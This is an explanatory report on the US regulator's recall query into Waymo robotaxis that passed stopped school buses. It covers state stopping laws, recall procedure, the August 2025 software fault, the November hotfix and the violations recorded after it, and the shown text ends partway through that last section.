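# The US recall query into Waymo robotaxis that pass stopped school buses

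## School bus stops, robotaxis and US vehicle recalls

RQ26006 is an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, into 2,895 driverless taxis operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. NHTSA opened it on November 6, 2026 and announced it on November 9. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped, with red lights flashing, to let children on or off. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software repair on all the affected cars by November 17, 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA has identified came after that date, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The investigation is a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall was adequate, and NHTSA is examining both the repair and the cause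 of the later incidents. The news site Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that opening a query is not a finding that the repair failed. A query can, however, lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

### The school bus stopping rule

American school buses often stop in the traffic lane, and some children have to cross the road in front of the bus, so the law requires the traffic around it to stop. NHTSA's *Reducing the Illegal Passing of School Buses*, a guide for states and school districts, describes the usual sequence. As the bus nears its stop, the driver switches on flashing amber lights, and motorists should slow down and prepare to stop. Once the bus has stopped, the driver switches on flashing red lights and extends the stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the left side of the bus. Motorists must then stop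 and wait.

Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper and makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them. The Atlanta incident that first drew NHTSA's attention to Waymo involved both this arm and the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car that came out of a side street, stopped, and then steered around the front of the bus. It passed the crossing control arm close to children who were getting off, and then the stop arm on the other side.

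In 1934, the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law for the states, let drivers pass a stopped school bus at a reasonable speed of no more than 10 mph. A later version required them to stop before passing. The states eventually settled on the present rule, under which drivers must stop and remain stopped until the bus turns off its signals. Waymo's cars often broke this rule by slowing or stopping for a bus and then moving off too soon.

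Texas matters most here because Austin's school district has recorded more Waymo violations than any other district named in public reports. Under Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus "from either direction" must stop before reaching it if its visual signal is on. The driver may not go on until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the motorist to proceed, or the signal goes out. Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 547.701* describes the signal as alternately flashing red lights, two at the front and two at the rear, so the legal duty depends on the lights. *School bus safety*, from the state's transport department (TxDOT), tells drivers more simply not to pass if they see either flashing red lights or an extended stop sign.

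The main exception in Texas is for divided highways, where a driver need not stop for a bus on a separate roadway. Roadways count as separate only if they have between them a space where vehicles may not drive, a physical barrier, or a clearly marked dividing section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane down the middle is not enough. Another exception covers loading zones on controlled-access highways where pedestrians may not cross. East Oltorf Street in Austin, where a Waymo car passed a bus in January 2026, has two through lanes each way, a left-turn lane and no divider, so an eastbound car must stop there for a bus in the westbound lanes.

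A first offense under the Texas section carries a fine of $500 to $1,250, and a second within five years carries a fine of $1,000 to $2,000. Austin also uses stop-arm cameras, which sit on the bus and record vehicles that pass while the arm is out. The citation costs $300 and goes by mail to the vehicle's registered owner, which is Waymo in the case of its robotaxis.

Other states draw the lines elsewhere. Wright, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *State Laws on School Bus Passing*, compared the law as it stood in April 2022 in 54 jurisdictions: the 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. All 54 require traffic coming from behind the bus to stop. They differ on traffic coming towards it:

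| Type of road | Oncoming traffic must always stop | Depends on the number of lanes | Oncoming traffic need not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 42 | 12 | 0 |
| Divided | 5 | 9 | 40 |

The differences affect cities where Waymo operates. On an undivided street with four lanes, an oncoming car must stop in Texas but not in California. On a multilane road with a center turn lane, oncoming traffic must stop in Texas but not in Georgia. Software that drives in both Atlanta and Austin has to detect the bus and its signals, identify the road layout, and apply the right state's rule.

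Human drivers often break these laws. The national association of state school transport directors estimated from a survey of bus drivers that motorists illegally passed school buses more than 43.5 million times in the 2022–23 school year. Few of those passes end in a crash, but 78 children aged 18 or younger died as pedestrians on their way to or from a school bus between 2012 and 2021. In a national survey of about 3,500 people, about 30% thought that motorists passed illegally because they did not care, 26% because they were in a hurry and 24% because they did not know the law. Fines and public education are meant to address such causes, but a fault in a robotaxi's software needs an engineering repair. One software release can put the fault or the repair into thousands of cars.

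### Robotaxis and Level 4 automation

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi that passengers usually order through a phone app. Its automated driving system (ADS), made up of onboard hardware and software, does all the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a human could. Waymo classes its system as Level 4.

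The National Transportation Safety Board explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 vehicle handles every part of driving without human intervention, but only within particular areas or conditions. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. If something goes wrong, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. This separates Level 4 from the driver-assistance features in many private cars, which steer and brake while a human watches the road and remains responsible.

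Level 4 automation still allows human advice. A Waymo car can send a question to a person in a distant office and use the answer while it keeps driving itself. This is called remote assistance.

The query concerns cars with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, including the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV. When NHTSA began looking at the school bus problem in October 2025, it estimated that about 2,000 of these cars were driving a combined total of roughly two million miles a week. The agency reasoned that, at that mileage, the incident in Atlanta was unlikely to be the only one. The fleet has grown since. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts Waymo's whole driverless fleet at 4,488 vehicles at the end of November 2026, well above the 2,895 that the query covers.

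Waymo owns and operates these cars. An ordinary carmaker loses track of many of its vehicles after selling them and has to persuade their owners to bring them in for repair. Waymo can check which software each car is running and replace it remotely with an over-the-air update. It can also keep its cars away from a street, or off the road at certain hours, without asking any customer to give up a vehicle.

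### How recalls work in the United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve models before they go on sale. NHTSA checks and investigates afterwards. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and remedy it free of charge. The report, filed on a form named after Part 573 of the federal regulations, must identify the defect, the affected products and the remedy.

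A product can have a safety defect without violating a federal standard. In Waymo's filing on the school bus problem, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the lines for naming a federal standard are blank. The filing is based instead on the risk that a car driving past a stopped school bus is more likely to hit someone than a car that stays where it is. Waymo said the fault had not caused any collisions.

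The "E" in 25E084 stands for equipment. Federal recall law covers both vehicles and motor vehicle equipment, which includes a vehicle's systems and components. An ADS is such a system, and its software controls when the car brakes and starts moving, so a software error can be as dangerous as a faulty brake line. Waymo therefore listed the recalled product as its fifth-generation ADS software, from the August 20, 2025 release up to but not including the November 5, 2025 release, and counted 3,067 affected units.

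In US law, a vehicle recall is a formal declaration of a defect together with a duty to fix it, though the word commonly suggests cars going back to a workshop. A recall does not by itself forbid anyone to drive the vehicle. Waymo had already updated every affected car when it filed the school bus recall in December 2025. It told NHTSA that it owned all of them, so there were no other owners to notify and no repairs left to schedule.

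Taking cars off a road is a separate decision from a recall, and a manufacturer may make it before, during or after one. In 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes of a different problem, the subject of NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). According to its filing with NHTSA, the company then decided on June 8 to conduct a recall, began updating the software on June 16, and started returning its cars to the freeways on June 25.

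Waymo described the school bus recall as voluntary, and the local news outlet Community Impact repeated the word. Carmakers use it for almost any recall that NHTSA has not ordered, but a company must still report a safety defect it knows about. Before Waymo announced the recall, Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had written to ask whether the company had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it.

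### NHTSA and the NTSB

Two federal bodies with quite different powers are investigating Waymo's conduct around school buses. NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, enforces vehicle safety law. Its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) investigates possible defects and checks whether recalls have worked. ODI usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation, and can require a company to hand over information. On December 3, 2025, it sent Waymo questions about how its cars behave around school buses, with answers due by January 20. If a manufacturer refuses to recall a defective product, NHTSA can order a recall, which the manufacturer can contest in court.

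The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency, best known for investigating plane crashes. It determines the probable cause of an accident or incident and recommends ways to prevent another. It cannot order a recall, fine a company or take a car off the road. Its school bus investigation covers an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 and similar ones reported by the same school district. Waymo and the district are parties to the investigation. The NTSB may therefore explain why a car passed a bus, but NHTSA decides whether Waymo has met its duties under recall law.

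### Timeline

- **August 20, 2025:** Date of the Waymo software release in which the fault first appears. Waymo deploys it broadly in mid-September.
- **September 22, 2025:** A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children are getting off.
- **October 17, 2025:** NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE25013.
- **November 5–17, 2025:** Waymo installs the repaired software across the affected fleet.
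- **November 20, 2025:** Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses carry students.
- **December 10, 2025:** Waymo files recall 25E084 with NHTSA.
- **January 12, 2026:** A Waymo car in Austin passes a stopped school bus after a remote worker wrongly tells it that the bus has no active signals.
- **November 6, 2026:** NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, which it announces three days later.

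## Why the cars drove on while buses were still stopped

Waymo told NHTSA that a software change in August 2025 made its cars move off too early, because the system wrongly calculated that the cars were holding up the bus or another vehicle. This explanation fits incidents in which a car slowed or stopped and then drove on. It fits less well with videos of cars that never stopped, and it cannot explain any violation that happened before the cars were running the changed software.

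### The Atlanta incident

The incident of September 22, 2025 became widely known through a cell phone video. The opening summary from NHTSA gives the car's movements around the bus, which had its red lights flashing:

1. The car came up to the right side of the bus from a perpendicular side street and stopped.
2. It turned briefly to the right, which kept it from running into the bus's right front end.
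3. It turned left across the front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm near students who were getting off on the right side.
4. It turned further left and drove down the road along the entire left side of the bus, past the stop arm.

The route was in effect a left turn out of the side street, curving around the front of a bus that blocked the way.

Waymo's public explanation appears in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, a report by the Austin television station KXAN. The company said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and the car kept a safe distance from the children. The claim about visibility is plausible for the moment when the car stopped, because the car was to the right of the bus, while the stop arm is on the left and the red lights face forwards and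 backwards. But the car then crossed in front of the bus and drove down its left side, and it kept going even though the front lights and the stop arm should both have come into view.

Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA also describes an event on September 22, which the company calls the first known result of the fault. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own fleet monitoring, and no citation followed. The filing does not name the city. In NHTSA's account of the Atlanta incident, the car stopped, and the agency learned of it from a media report. The two accounts may therefore describe separate incidents on the same day, or the same incident loosely.

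If the two accounts describe the same incident, Waymo told the public that the bus's signals were hidden and told the regulator that the car yielded to the bus, then moved to get out of the way. If they describe different incidents, the filing's chronology leaves out the one that prompted the federal investigation.

### The fault in the August 2025 software

Waymo designed its ADS to keep clear of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This is sensible in ordinary traffic, where a robotaxi that blocks a city bus delays everyone on board. According to the filing, the car began to yield to a stopped school bus by stopping or slowing down, but while it was yielding, the software calculated that it might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

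The software had features for keeping clear of priority vehicles before August 2025. Waymo says the misbehavior appeared only with the August 20 release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An ADS needs these predictions because it has to choose a path before others move. For example, a pedestrian at the curb may step out, or a bus at a stop may pull away. The planning software uses the predictions as inputs, so a change in them can cause a wrong move even when the planning code is unchanged.

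As a simplified example, suppose the planner has an instruction to clear the road whenever a bus is about to move into the car's space. As long as the car predicts that a bus with flashing red lights will stay where it is, the instruction is never triggered at a school bus stop, so no amount of driving reveals that it could be dangerous there. If a new prediction method is more likely to forecast that the bus will leave, the same instruction can send the car forward while children are still getting off. The filing does not describe the actual rule, and the line for describing the cause is blank.

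Waymo's description of the repair points to a further weakness, that the old software could put moving out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. The company said the new software no longer does this. If the old software had always put the school bus stop first, a mistaken forecast about the bus would have done no harm, because the car would have waited anyway. On this reading, the August release exposed an existing flaw.

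The school calendar may have helped hide the problem. Austin's school year began on August 19, the day before the release date, so the cars would have met few school buses in service during the preceding weeks of summer. Waymo does not mention this, but it would help explain how the changed software could reach most of the fleet before anyone noticed.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on the safety of autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, objects to part of this account in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He argues that a car has no reason to make way for a school bus that isn't going anywhere until its door is closed and its signals are off. He adds that the cars seen stopping and then going were generally not moving to unblock the bus. The Atlanta car, if the same fault affected it, is an example, because it was waiting beside the bus and drove across the front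 of it, which put it more in the way. Waymo's wording could also refer to a different priority vehicle, such as a city bus stuck behind the robotaxi. Otherwise the software misjudged the scene, as Waymo concedes.

### Where a pass can begin

A robotaxi can drive past a stopped school bus for reasons other than a prediction error. The car has to detect the bus, read its signals, forecast what the bus and the people around it will do, and plan a path. It may also send a question to a remote worker. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which the agency sent Waymo that December, covers all of these steps. The agency asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, and what criteria the automated driving system or a remote worker uses to decide that a car may go. For each incident, it also asked for video with matching renderings of the car's planned path and speed and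 the predicted movements of other road users.

Errors at different steps should leave different traces on a bus camera, though the match is rough:

| Step | Error | Likely appearance on video |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the bus | The software misses the bus or classes it as another kind of vehicle | The car passes at normal speed, or steers around the bus as if it were a parked truck |
| Reading the signals | The software identifies the bus but misses the lights or stop arm | The car passes without stopping, or brakes late, when already beside the bus |
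| Predicting | The software forecasts that the bus is about to leave | The car slows or stops, then moves off with the signals still on |
| Planning | The software puts another aim ahead of waiting | The car slows or stops, then moves off with the signals still on |
| Remote assistance | A human gives the car a wrong answer | The car stops, waits for the answer, then moves off with the signals still on |

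A car that drives straight past most likely had trouble detecting the bus or reading its signals. A car that stops and then leaves could have gone wrong at any of several steps, and the footage alone will not show which. Identifying the step requires the software's records, so the agency asked for the renderings.

### Comparing the account with the videos

KXAN obtained videos of the Austin violations and found that some cars did not stop. Others drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms, stopped abruptly alongside the bus, and then passed the second arm. Still others stopped briefly, then drove around the bus a few seconds later. Children were visible in six of the videos the station reviewed.

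Waymo's explanation covers the cars that stopped briefly and moved off. Koopman's main objection is that many of the incidents did not involve a car visibly stopping or even slowing, and that at least one car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. The filing is a little broader than this suggests, because it describes cars that were "stopped or stopping", and the car in the first known event only slowed to 5 mph. Waymo has not said that any car started to yield and canceled the maneuver too quickly for a viewer to see a change in speed, though this is possible in principle. A failure to register the bus or its signals is a simpler explanation for a car that never reacted. As Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA still defines the defect as passing a bus "after initially slowing or stopping", which excludes cars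 that drove straight past.

A video from November 14, 2025, shows a Waymo car on South First Street in Austin stopping while a student crosses in front of it, then accelerating before the student is out of the road. This seems to fit the fault described in the filing, but it is equally possible that the car stopped for the student without taking account of the bus, and left as soon as its own lane was clear. Waymo told KXAN that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. That is compatible with the video only if "path" means the strip of road directly ahead of the car. The stopping rule applies wherever the child is, because a child may turn back or run.

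Two later incidents point towards trouble with reading signals. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, describing a pass on December 1, 2025. The bus had already been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car went by. By then Waymo had installed the repair on every affected car, so the fault from August should have been gone.

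The other is the January 12, 2026, incident, in which a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer. According to the NTSB, the car had stopped in clear weather and daylight, facing a bus with strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The prompt, which came before the worker's error, suggests that the software had not determined from its own sensors whether the signals were on.

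Those signals are harder for a machine to read than they look. A camera takes a series of still frames, and any one of them may catch a flashing lamp while it is dark, so the software has to combine several frames to tell that the lamp is flashing. A stop arm is a flat plate that almost disappears when seen edge-on. Lamps also differ between buses and look different at dawn than in full sun. In a statement that Koopman quotes, Waymo said it had collected data with the Austin district on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that cars trying to get out of the way were not the only problem, though it does not prove that misread lights caused any particular violation.

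### Assertive driving and end-to-end learning

Other explanations concern how Waymo now builds its software and wants its cars to drive, rather than an individual fault. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) links the violations to the company's stated goal of making its cars more "confidently assertive". Overcautious robotaxis hold up traffic and annoy other drivers, so a company has good reason to make them bolder, but they may also pick up bad human habits. A feature that moves a car along so that it does not block a bus similarly discourages waiting. The article does not show, however, that Waymo changed any assertiveness setting in August 2025, or that such a change led a car to pass a stopped school bus.

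Wendy Ju, an expert in human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that driving often requires a judgment between different things a driver is supposed to do. That fits the conflict in Waymo's filing, where the car should neither block a bus nor pass it. Koopman rejects the idea that the situation is hard, and calls passing a bus that is loading children one of the most clear-cut violations there is. Ju and Koopman can both be right, because the law is clear about which duty comes first, but engineers still have to make the software follow that order in every situation.

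Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, told The Verge that the problem may come from a shift towards end-to-end learning. In an older, modular system, separate pieces of software detect objects, classify them and apply explicit safety rules. An end-to-end system replaces much of this with a single model that turns sensor data into driving decisions, using patterns learned from large amounts of human driving. The result can look more natural, but engineers cannot correct a learned pattern by rewriting a rule. They have to train the model further and then check that it behaves properly in cases they did not think of. Human driving is also poor training data for this situation, because people often pass school buses illegally.

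Cummings said the incidents had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture", and that she suspected many robotaxi companies were making such a change. Waymo says it uses a mixture of both approaches. Koopman raises the same idea but calls it speculation. He had predicted that end-to-end learning would do better in normal driving but be hard to control when engineers tried to fix rare cases, and he thinks the repeated trouble with school buses might be an example.

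Nothing public confirms this theory. The filing refers to a method for predicting what others will do and to a separate determination that the car is impeding someone, which sounds more like a system with distinct parts. Those parts could be learned models, so the wording does not rule out the theory. The theory would explain why a repair aimed at one cause did not end the violations, but so would the simpler possibility that there were several unrelated errors from the start.

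Waymo cars have had a similar problem with police officers, which suggests that the difficulty may extend beyond buses. In late 2025 Austin police said they had seen Waymo cars drive around officers and ignore their directions when the traffic light was green. Rivers reported that Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet in November 2026, partly because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In both settings a car has to stay stopped because of a temporary signal, even when the usual cues indicate that it may go. The similarity is worth investigating, but it does not establish a common cause.

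### Violations before the August release was widespread

The dates of the violations offer a way to test Waymo's account without relying on anyone's interpretation of a video. The August 20 release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, so violations before then would need another explanation, unless they involved one of the few cars that may have received the release early.

Austin's records may include violations from before the broad deployment. FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, reported that the district's 19 videos were recorded between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. KXAN, working from district records, counted the same 19 violations "since the first week of school". A violation in that first week would predate the broad deployment by about a month. But both reports may only be giving the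 start of the count, and neither lists the violations by date.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, reports 19 violations and includes a record of them. Three weeks later, in its recall filing, Waymo identified only 12 citations as related to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations are missing from the list. They may have happened before September 25 or had other causes. Waymo may also have left out violations that it had not finished analyzing or had not yet been cited for.

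The same question arises in Atlanta, but less clearly. Spotlight South Cobb News' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports six violations there between May and December 2025. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) says that by late January the school system had counted nine since May. A violation in May would have come three months before the release. However, Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) says that Waymo's cars began operating in the city over the summer, so May could be the start of the period searched rather than the date of a violation. Atlanta police told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that they had sent Waymo six notices of violation, each with a $1,000 fine. If Waymo included any of these among its 12 citations, even more of Austin's violations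 remain unexplained.

The strongest sign of an older problem is in Waymo's own chronology. Its engineers found the fault in October 2025 while analyzing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses with the stop arm out, which implies that some cars had done this before. Waymo also said that the repaired software included other improvements to behavior around school buses. The August release therefore probably made an existing problem worse, and undoing its effect would probably not have stopped every violation.

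NHTSA asked Waymo for every known incident in the three years before December 3, 2025, with the exact software version in each car, and for all relevant design changes since March 2020. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With those answers, the agency could work out how often the cars passed stopped buses under software versions earlier than the August release.

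## The November 2025 software repair and the December recall

Waymo's engineers diagnosed the fault in October 2025, and the company finished updating the fleet on November 17. It did not decide to recall the old software until December 2. That software had been off the road for about three weeks by the time NHTSA received the recall filing. Nearly everything public about the repair comes from that filing, which Waymo wrote.

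### From diagnosis to hotfix

In the chronology it gave NHTSA, Waymo says its engineers diagnosed the problem and worked on a repair in October, but it gives no day for either and omits the investigation that NHTSA opened on October 17. The exact dates bear on Koopman's claim that Waymo reacted only when public pressure started. If the engineers began in early October, they acted before the regulator but after the Atlanta video, which a local station aired in September, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo was more open about this in an earlier recall, over cars that hit gates and chains. Its chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) starts with the agency's investigation and states that software updates were already in progress by then.

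Waymo may also have made an earlier change. School Bus Fleet reports that the company said in October it had improved its systems since the Atlanta incident, but the filing lists no update that month. Waymo may have meant the changes its engineers were still preparing.

On October 30 Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the changes as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo's recall filings do not identify the committee's members. The committee can restrict where the cars drive, and it restricted freeway driving in spring 2026 after cars had entered construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The school bus chronology lists no comparable restriction for the weeks before the hotfix was ready. The committee also began an analysis of the "comparative safety risk" of the behavior, which probably supplied some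 of the figures on human drivers that Waymo's Safety Board reviewed a month later.

Waymo installed the hotfix in stages between November 5 and November 17. A staged rollout limits the damage if new software has a fault, because engineers can watch the first cars before they update the rest. It also meant that some cars kept the old behavior around school buses for up to 12 more days. Waymo has not said how many cars had the update on a given day, or which cities received it first.

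In Austin this led to at least a misunderstanding. On November 5, the first day of the rollout, Waymo sent Austin ISD a letter that the district said reassured it that updates "were in place to resolve the issue". The district then recorded five more violations and concluded that the updates were not working, but some or all of those cars may still have been waiting for the new software. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo told the district on November 17 that it had fixed the problem. Only violations from that date on are clear evidence against the repair.

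### What the new software does differently

The repair prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo does not say whether it also undid the August change to the cars' predictions. A repaired car may therefore still incorrectly determine that it is blocking a bus, but it should wait anyway. The new priority can help only if the car has detected the bus and its active signals.

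Waymo could in principle have returned the fleet to its software from before August 20, which the company says did not behave this way. The filing does not mention that option. Going back would have removed every other change in the newer releases, some of which may have made the cars safer.

The hotfix release also contained "other enhancements" to behavior around school buses, which Waymo mentions twice but doesn't describe. This makes the repair harder to judge from outside. If the cars passed fewer buses after November 17, either the new priorities or the enhancements might be the reason. Waymo was more specific in its freeway recall. In the amended filing it sent NHTSA on July 2, 2026, it listed better recognition of construction zones, a new ranking of hazards, and lower speeds when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

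### The scope of the recall

Waymo entered the dates of two software releases, August 20 and November 5, 2025, as the production dates on the recall form. The 3,067 recalled systems are those in cars capable of driverless operation. Waymo identified these cars from its records of each vehicle and its software.

Waymo estimated that 100% of these systems had the defect. Copies of a software release are identical, so every car had the fault, including cars that never encountered a school bus. The share can be much lower in a recall of mechanical parts, because a bad batch may contain many parts without the defect.

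The recall defines the product by its software version, so a car that passed a stopped school bus in December 2025 was running software outside the recall, even if it made the same mistake as before. Every system had moved to software outside the recall by November 17, before the recall existed.

### The decision to recall and the public statements

NHTSA emailed Waymo on November 24, a week after the rollout ended, to ask about a recall and whether the company had stopped driving during the hours the school district had named (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On December 2, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem and decided to hold a recall. The information it considered included the rates at which human drivers improperly pass school buses. The timing suggests that the email had some influence, but Waymo does not mention it, and the company had been analyzing the risk since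 October 30.

Waymo announced its decision late on Friday, December 5. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* quotes Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, as saying that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Peña also said that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure covers the cars' driving in general and is little evidence about this fault, because the cars had hit nobody while passing school buses and the crash record would have looked the same without the fault.

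Alongside Peña's statement, Waymo made a more relevant claim, that the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance to a level better than human drivers" in this area. It did not publish rates for its cars or for human drivers, or explain how it compared them. The claim is also weaker than what Waymo had told Austin's school district on November 17, because a car can pass fewer stopped buses than the average driver and still break the law. Waymo evidently did not consider the work finished, since Peña promised further analysis and "necessary fixes", and Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* quotes the company as saying it would implement more updates "as needed". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo nevertheless considered the fixes already made good enough to refuse the district's request to suspend service.

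Federal rules in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) require a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of determining that it is related to safety. Counted from December 2, that period ended on December 9. The public copy of Waymo's filing is dated December 10, but *Safety Recall NHTSA · 25E084000*, a recall website's entry for the case, lists December 8 as the date Waymo reported the defect. The December 10 date may belong to a revised version, so it is poor evidence that Waymo missed the deadline.

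NHTSA made the recall public on December 11. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports, citing the agency, that all the affected vehicles "were repaired by November 17". Waymo's filing supports this in the sense that every car had received the update. Eleven months later, NHTSA set out to examine whether the update had fixed the problem.

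### Filing after the repair

Carmakers usually file a recall notice while customers still have the defective vehicles, because the notice is meant to get those vehicles repaired. Waymo explained why its own recalls could work differently in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), which was about two of its cars that hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix. It said that a recall normally tells owners about a repair they need, whereas its notice told the public about an update it had already begun to deploy.

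In its 2025 recall over gates and chains, Waymo also completed the repair before filing. More than four months passed between the end of the rollout and the Safety Board's decision. In 2026 it filed two recalls before the repairs were complete. One was the freeway recall. The other, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and it filed the recall while still developing the final remedy.

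| Subject of the recall | Update on all affected cars | Safety Board decision | Date on the public filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicles | January 12, 2024 | Not given | February 2024 |
| Gates and chains | December 26, 2024 | May 1, 2025 | May 12, 2025 |
| School buses | November 17, 2025 | December 2, 2025 | December 10, 2025 |
| Flooded roads | In development at filing | April 24, 2026 | May 6, 2026 |
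| Freeway construction zones | June 29, 2026 | June 8, 2026 | June 17, 2026 |

Repairing first avoids leaving faulty software on the road while a company prepares a recall filing. But an early filing would have given school districts and parents a formal description of the defect while the cars still had it, and given NHTSA a chance to ask about the repair before Waymo had finished installing it.

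Koopman asks, "Why no recall for the first fix?" He counts three failures: the original software, the first fix, and the recall. His count looks too high, because the filing shows that the remedy in the December recall was the November hotfix. Waymo did file a recall for that fix, but later, and the recall put no new software into any car.

His question is still a reasonable one about timing. Waymo decided on a recall 33 days after it decided to issue a hotfix. The five-day limit did not apply during that time if, as Waymo's chronology implies, the company had not yet determined that the defect was related to safety. But such a late determination is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the hotfix and with a fault that sent cars past children getting off a bus. In Waymo's defense, an urgent update does not always mean a safety defect, and a rule that assumed it did would give companies a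 reason to hold such updates back. Even so, it is difficult to see how a month of comparison with human drivers could have helped Waymo determine whether this behavior was dangerous.

### The evidence in the filing

Waymo says it deployed the hotfix "following successful validation". It does not say whether it validated the software in simulation, on a closed course with a real bus, or on public roads with a human at the wheel. It also does not give a pass mark or a result, such as the number of test encounters in which the car remained stopped.

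For a safety defect, federal rules require a chronology of the main events behind the company's decision and a description of the repair program, but not test results showing that the repair works. Since Waymo had updated every car before it filed, the main thing left to establish was whether the software was effective.

The numbers Waymo gives concern the old software. The 12 citations it linked to the fault are a minimum count of illegal passes, because a citation requires somebody to record the car. The filing doesn't give the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo must have had some such measure, since its engineers had noticed "increased rates" in October.

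Waymo points out that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people were fully functional while its cars drove past the buses. This reduces the risk to children, but less so for a child who steps out from behind the bus, whom the sensors may not detect until the last moment.

On December 3, NHTSA had already asked Waymo for much of the missing evidence. It requested every test, simulation and analysis related to the problem, including work still planned, with the criteria, their values and the findings. It also asked why Waymo made each relevant software change and which cars received it, and requested the same details for any change Waymo might make in the following 120 days. Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep business information in its answers confidential, so the public may never see the results.

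The last of the 12 citations dates from three days before the rollout ended. The filing does not give that car's software version, but if the car already had the new software, the repair failed at least once during the rollout. The filing also omits the December 1 violation in Austin, which Community Impact counts as the district's 20th of the school year. The car in that violation had the repaired software, so either the repair had failed or the car had a different fault. Waymo does not discuss either possibility.

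## Violations recorded after the repair

Austin's school district has reported that Waymo cars passed its stopped buses at least seven times after November 17, 2025, the day the company finished installing the repair. The earliest violation was on December 1, 2025, and the latest with a public date was on March 25, 2026. The 19 Austin violations that news reports cite most often had all happened by November 14, so they include none of these seven.

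### From the camera to the citation

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of Austin's school buses carry cameras from a company called BusPatrol, which the district installed in 2024. KXAN dates the district's cameras to 2016, so BusPatrol may have replaced an older system. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, described the process in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*:

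1. The camera system picks out what looks like a violation and automatically sends the footage to BusPatrol.
2. BusPatrol's staff discard clips that they do not think show an offense under the Texas Transportation Code.
3. District police review the remaining clips and decide whether each one shows a violation.
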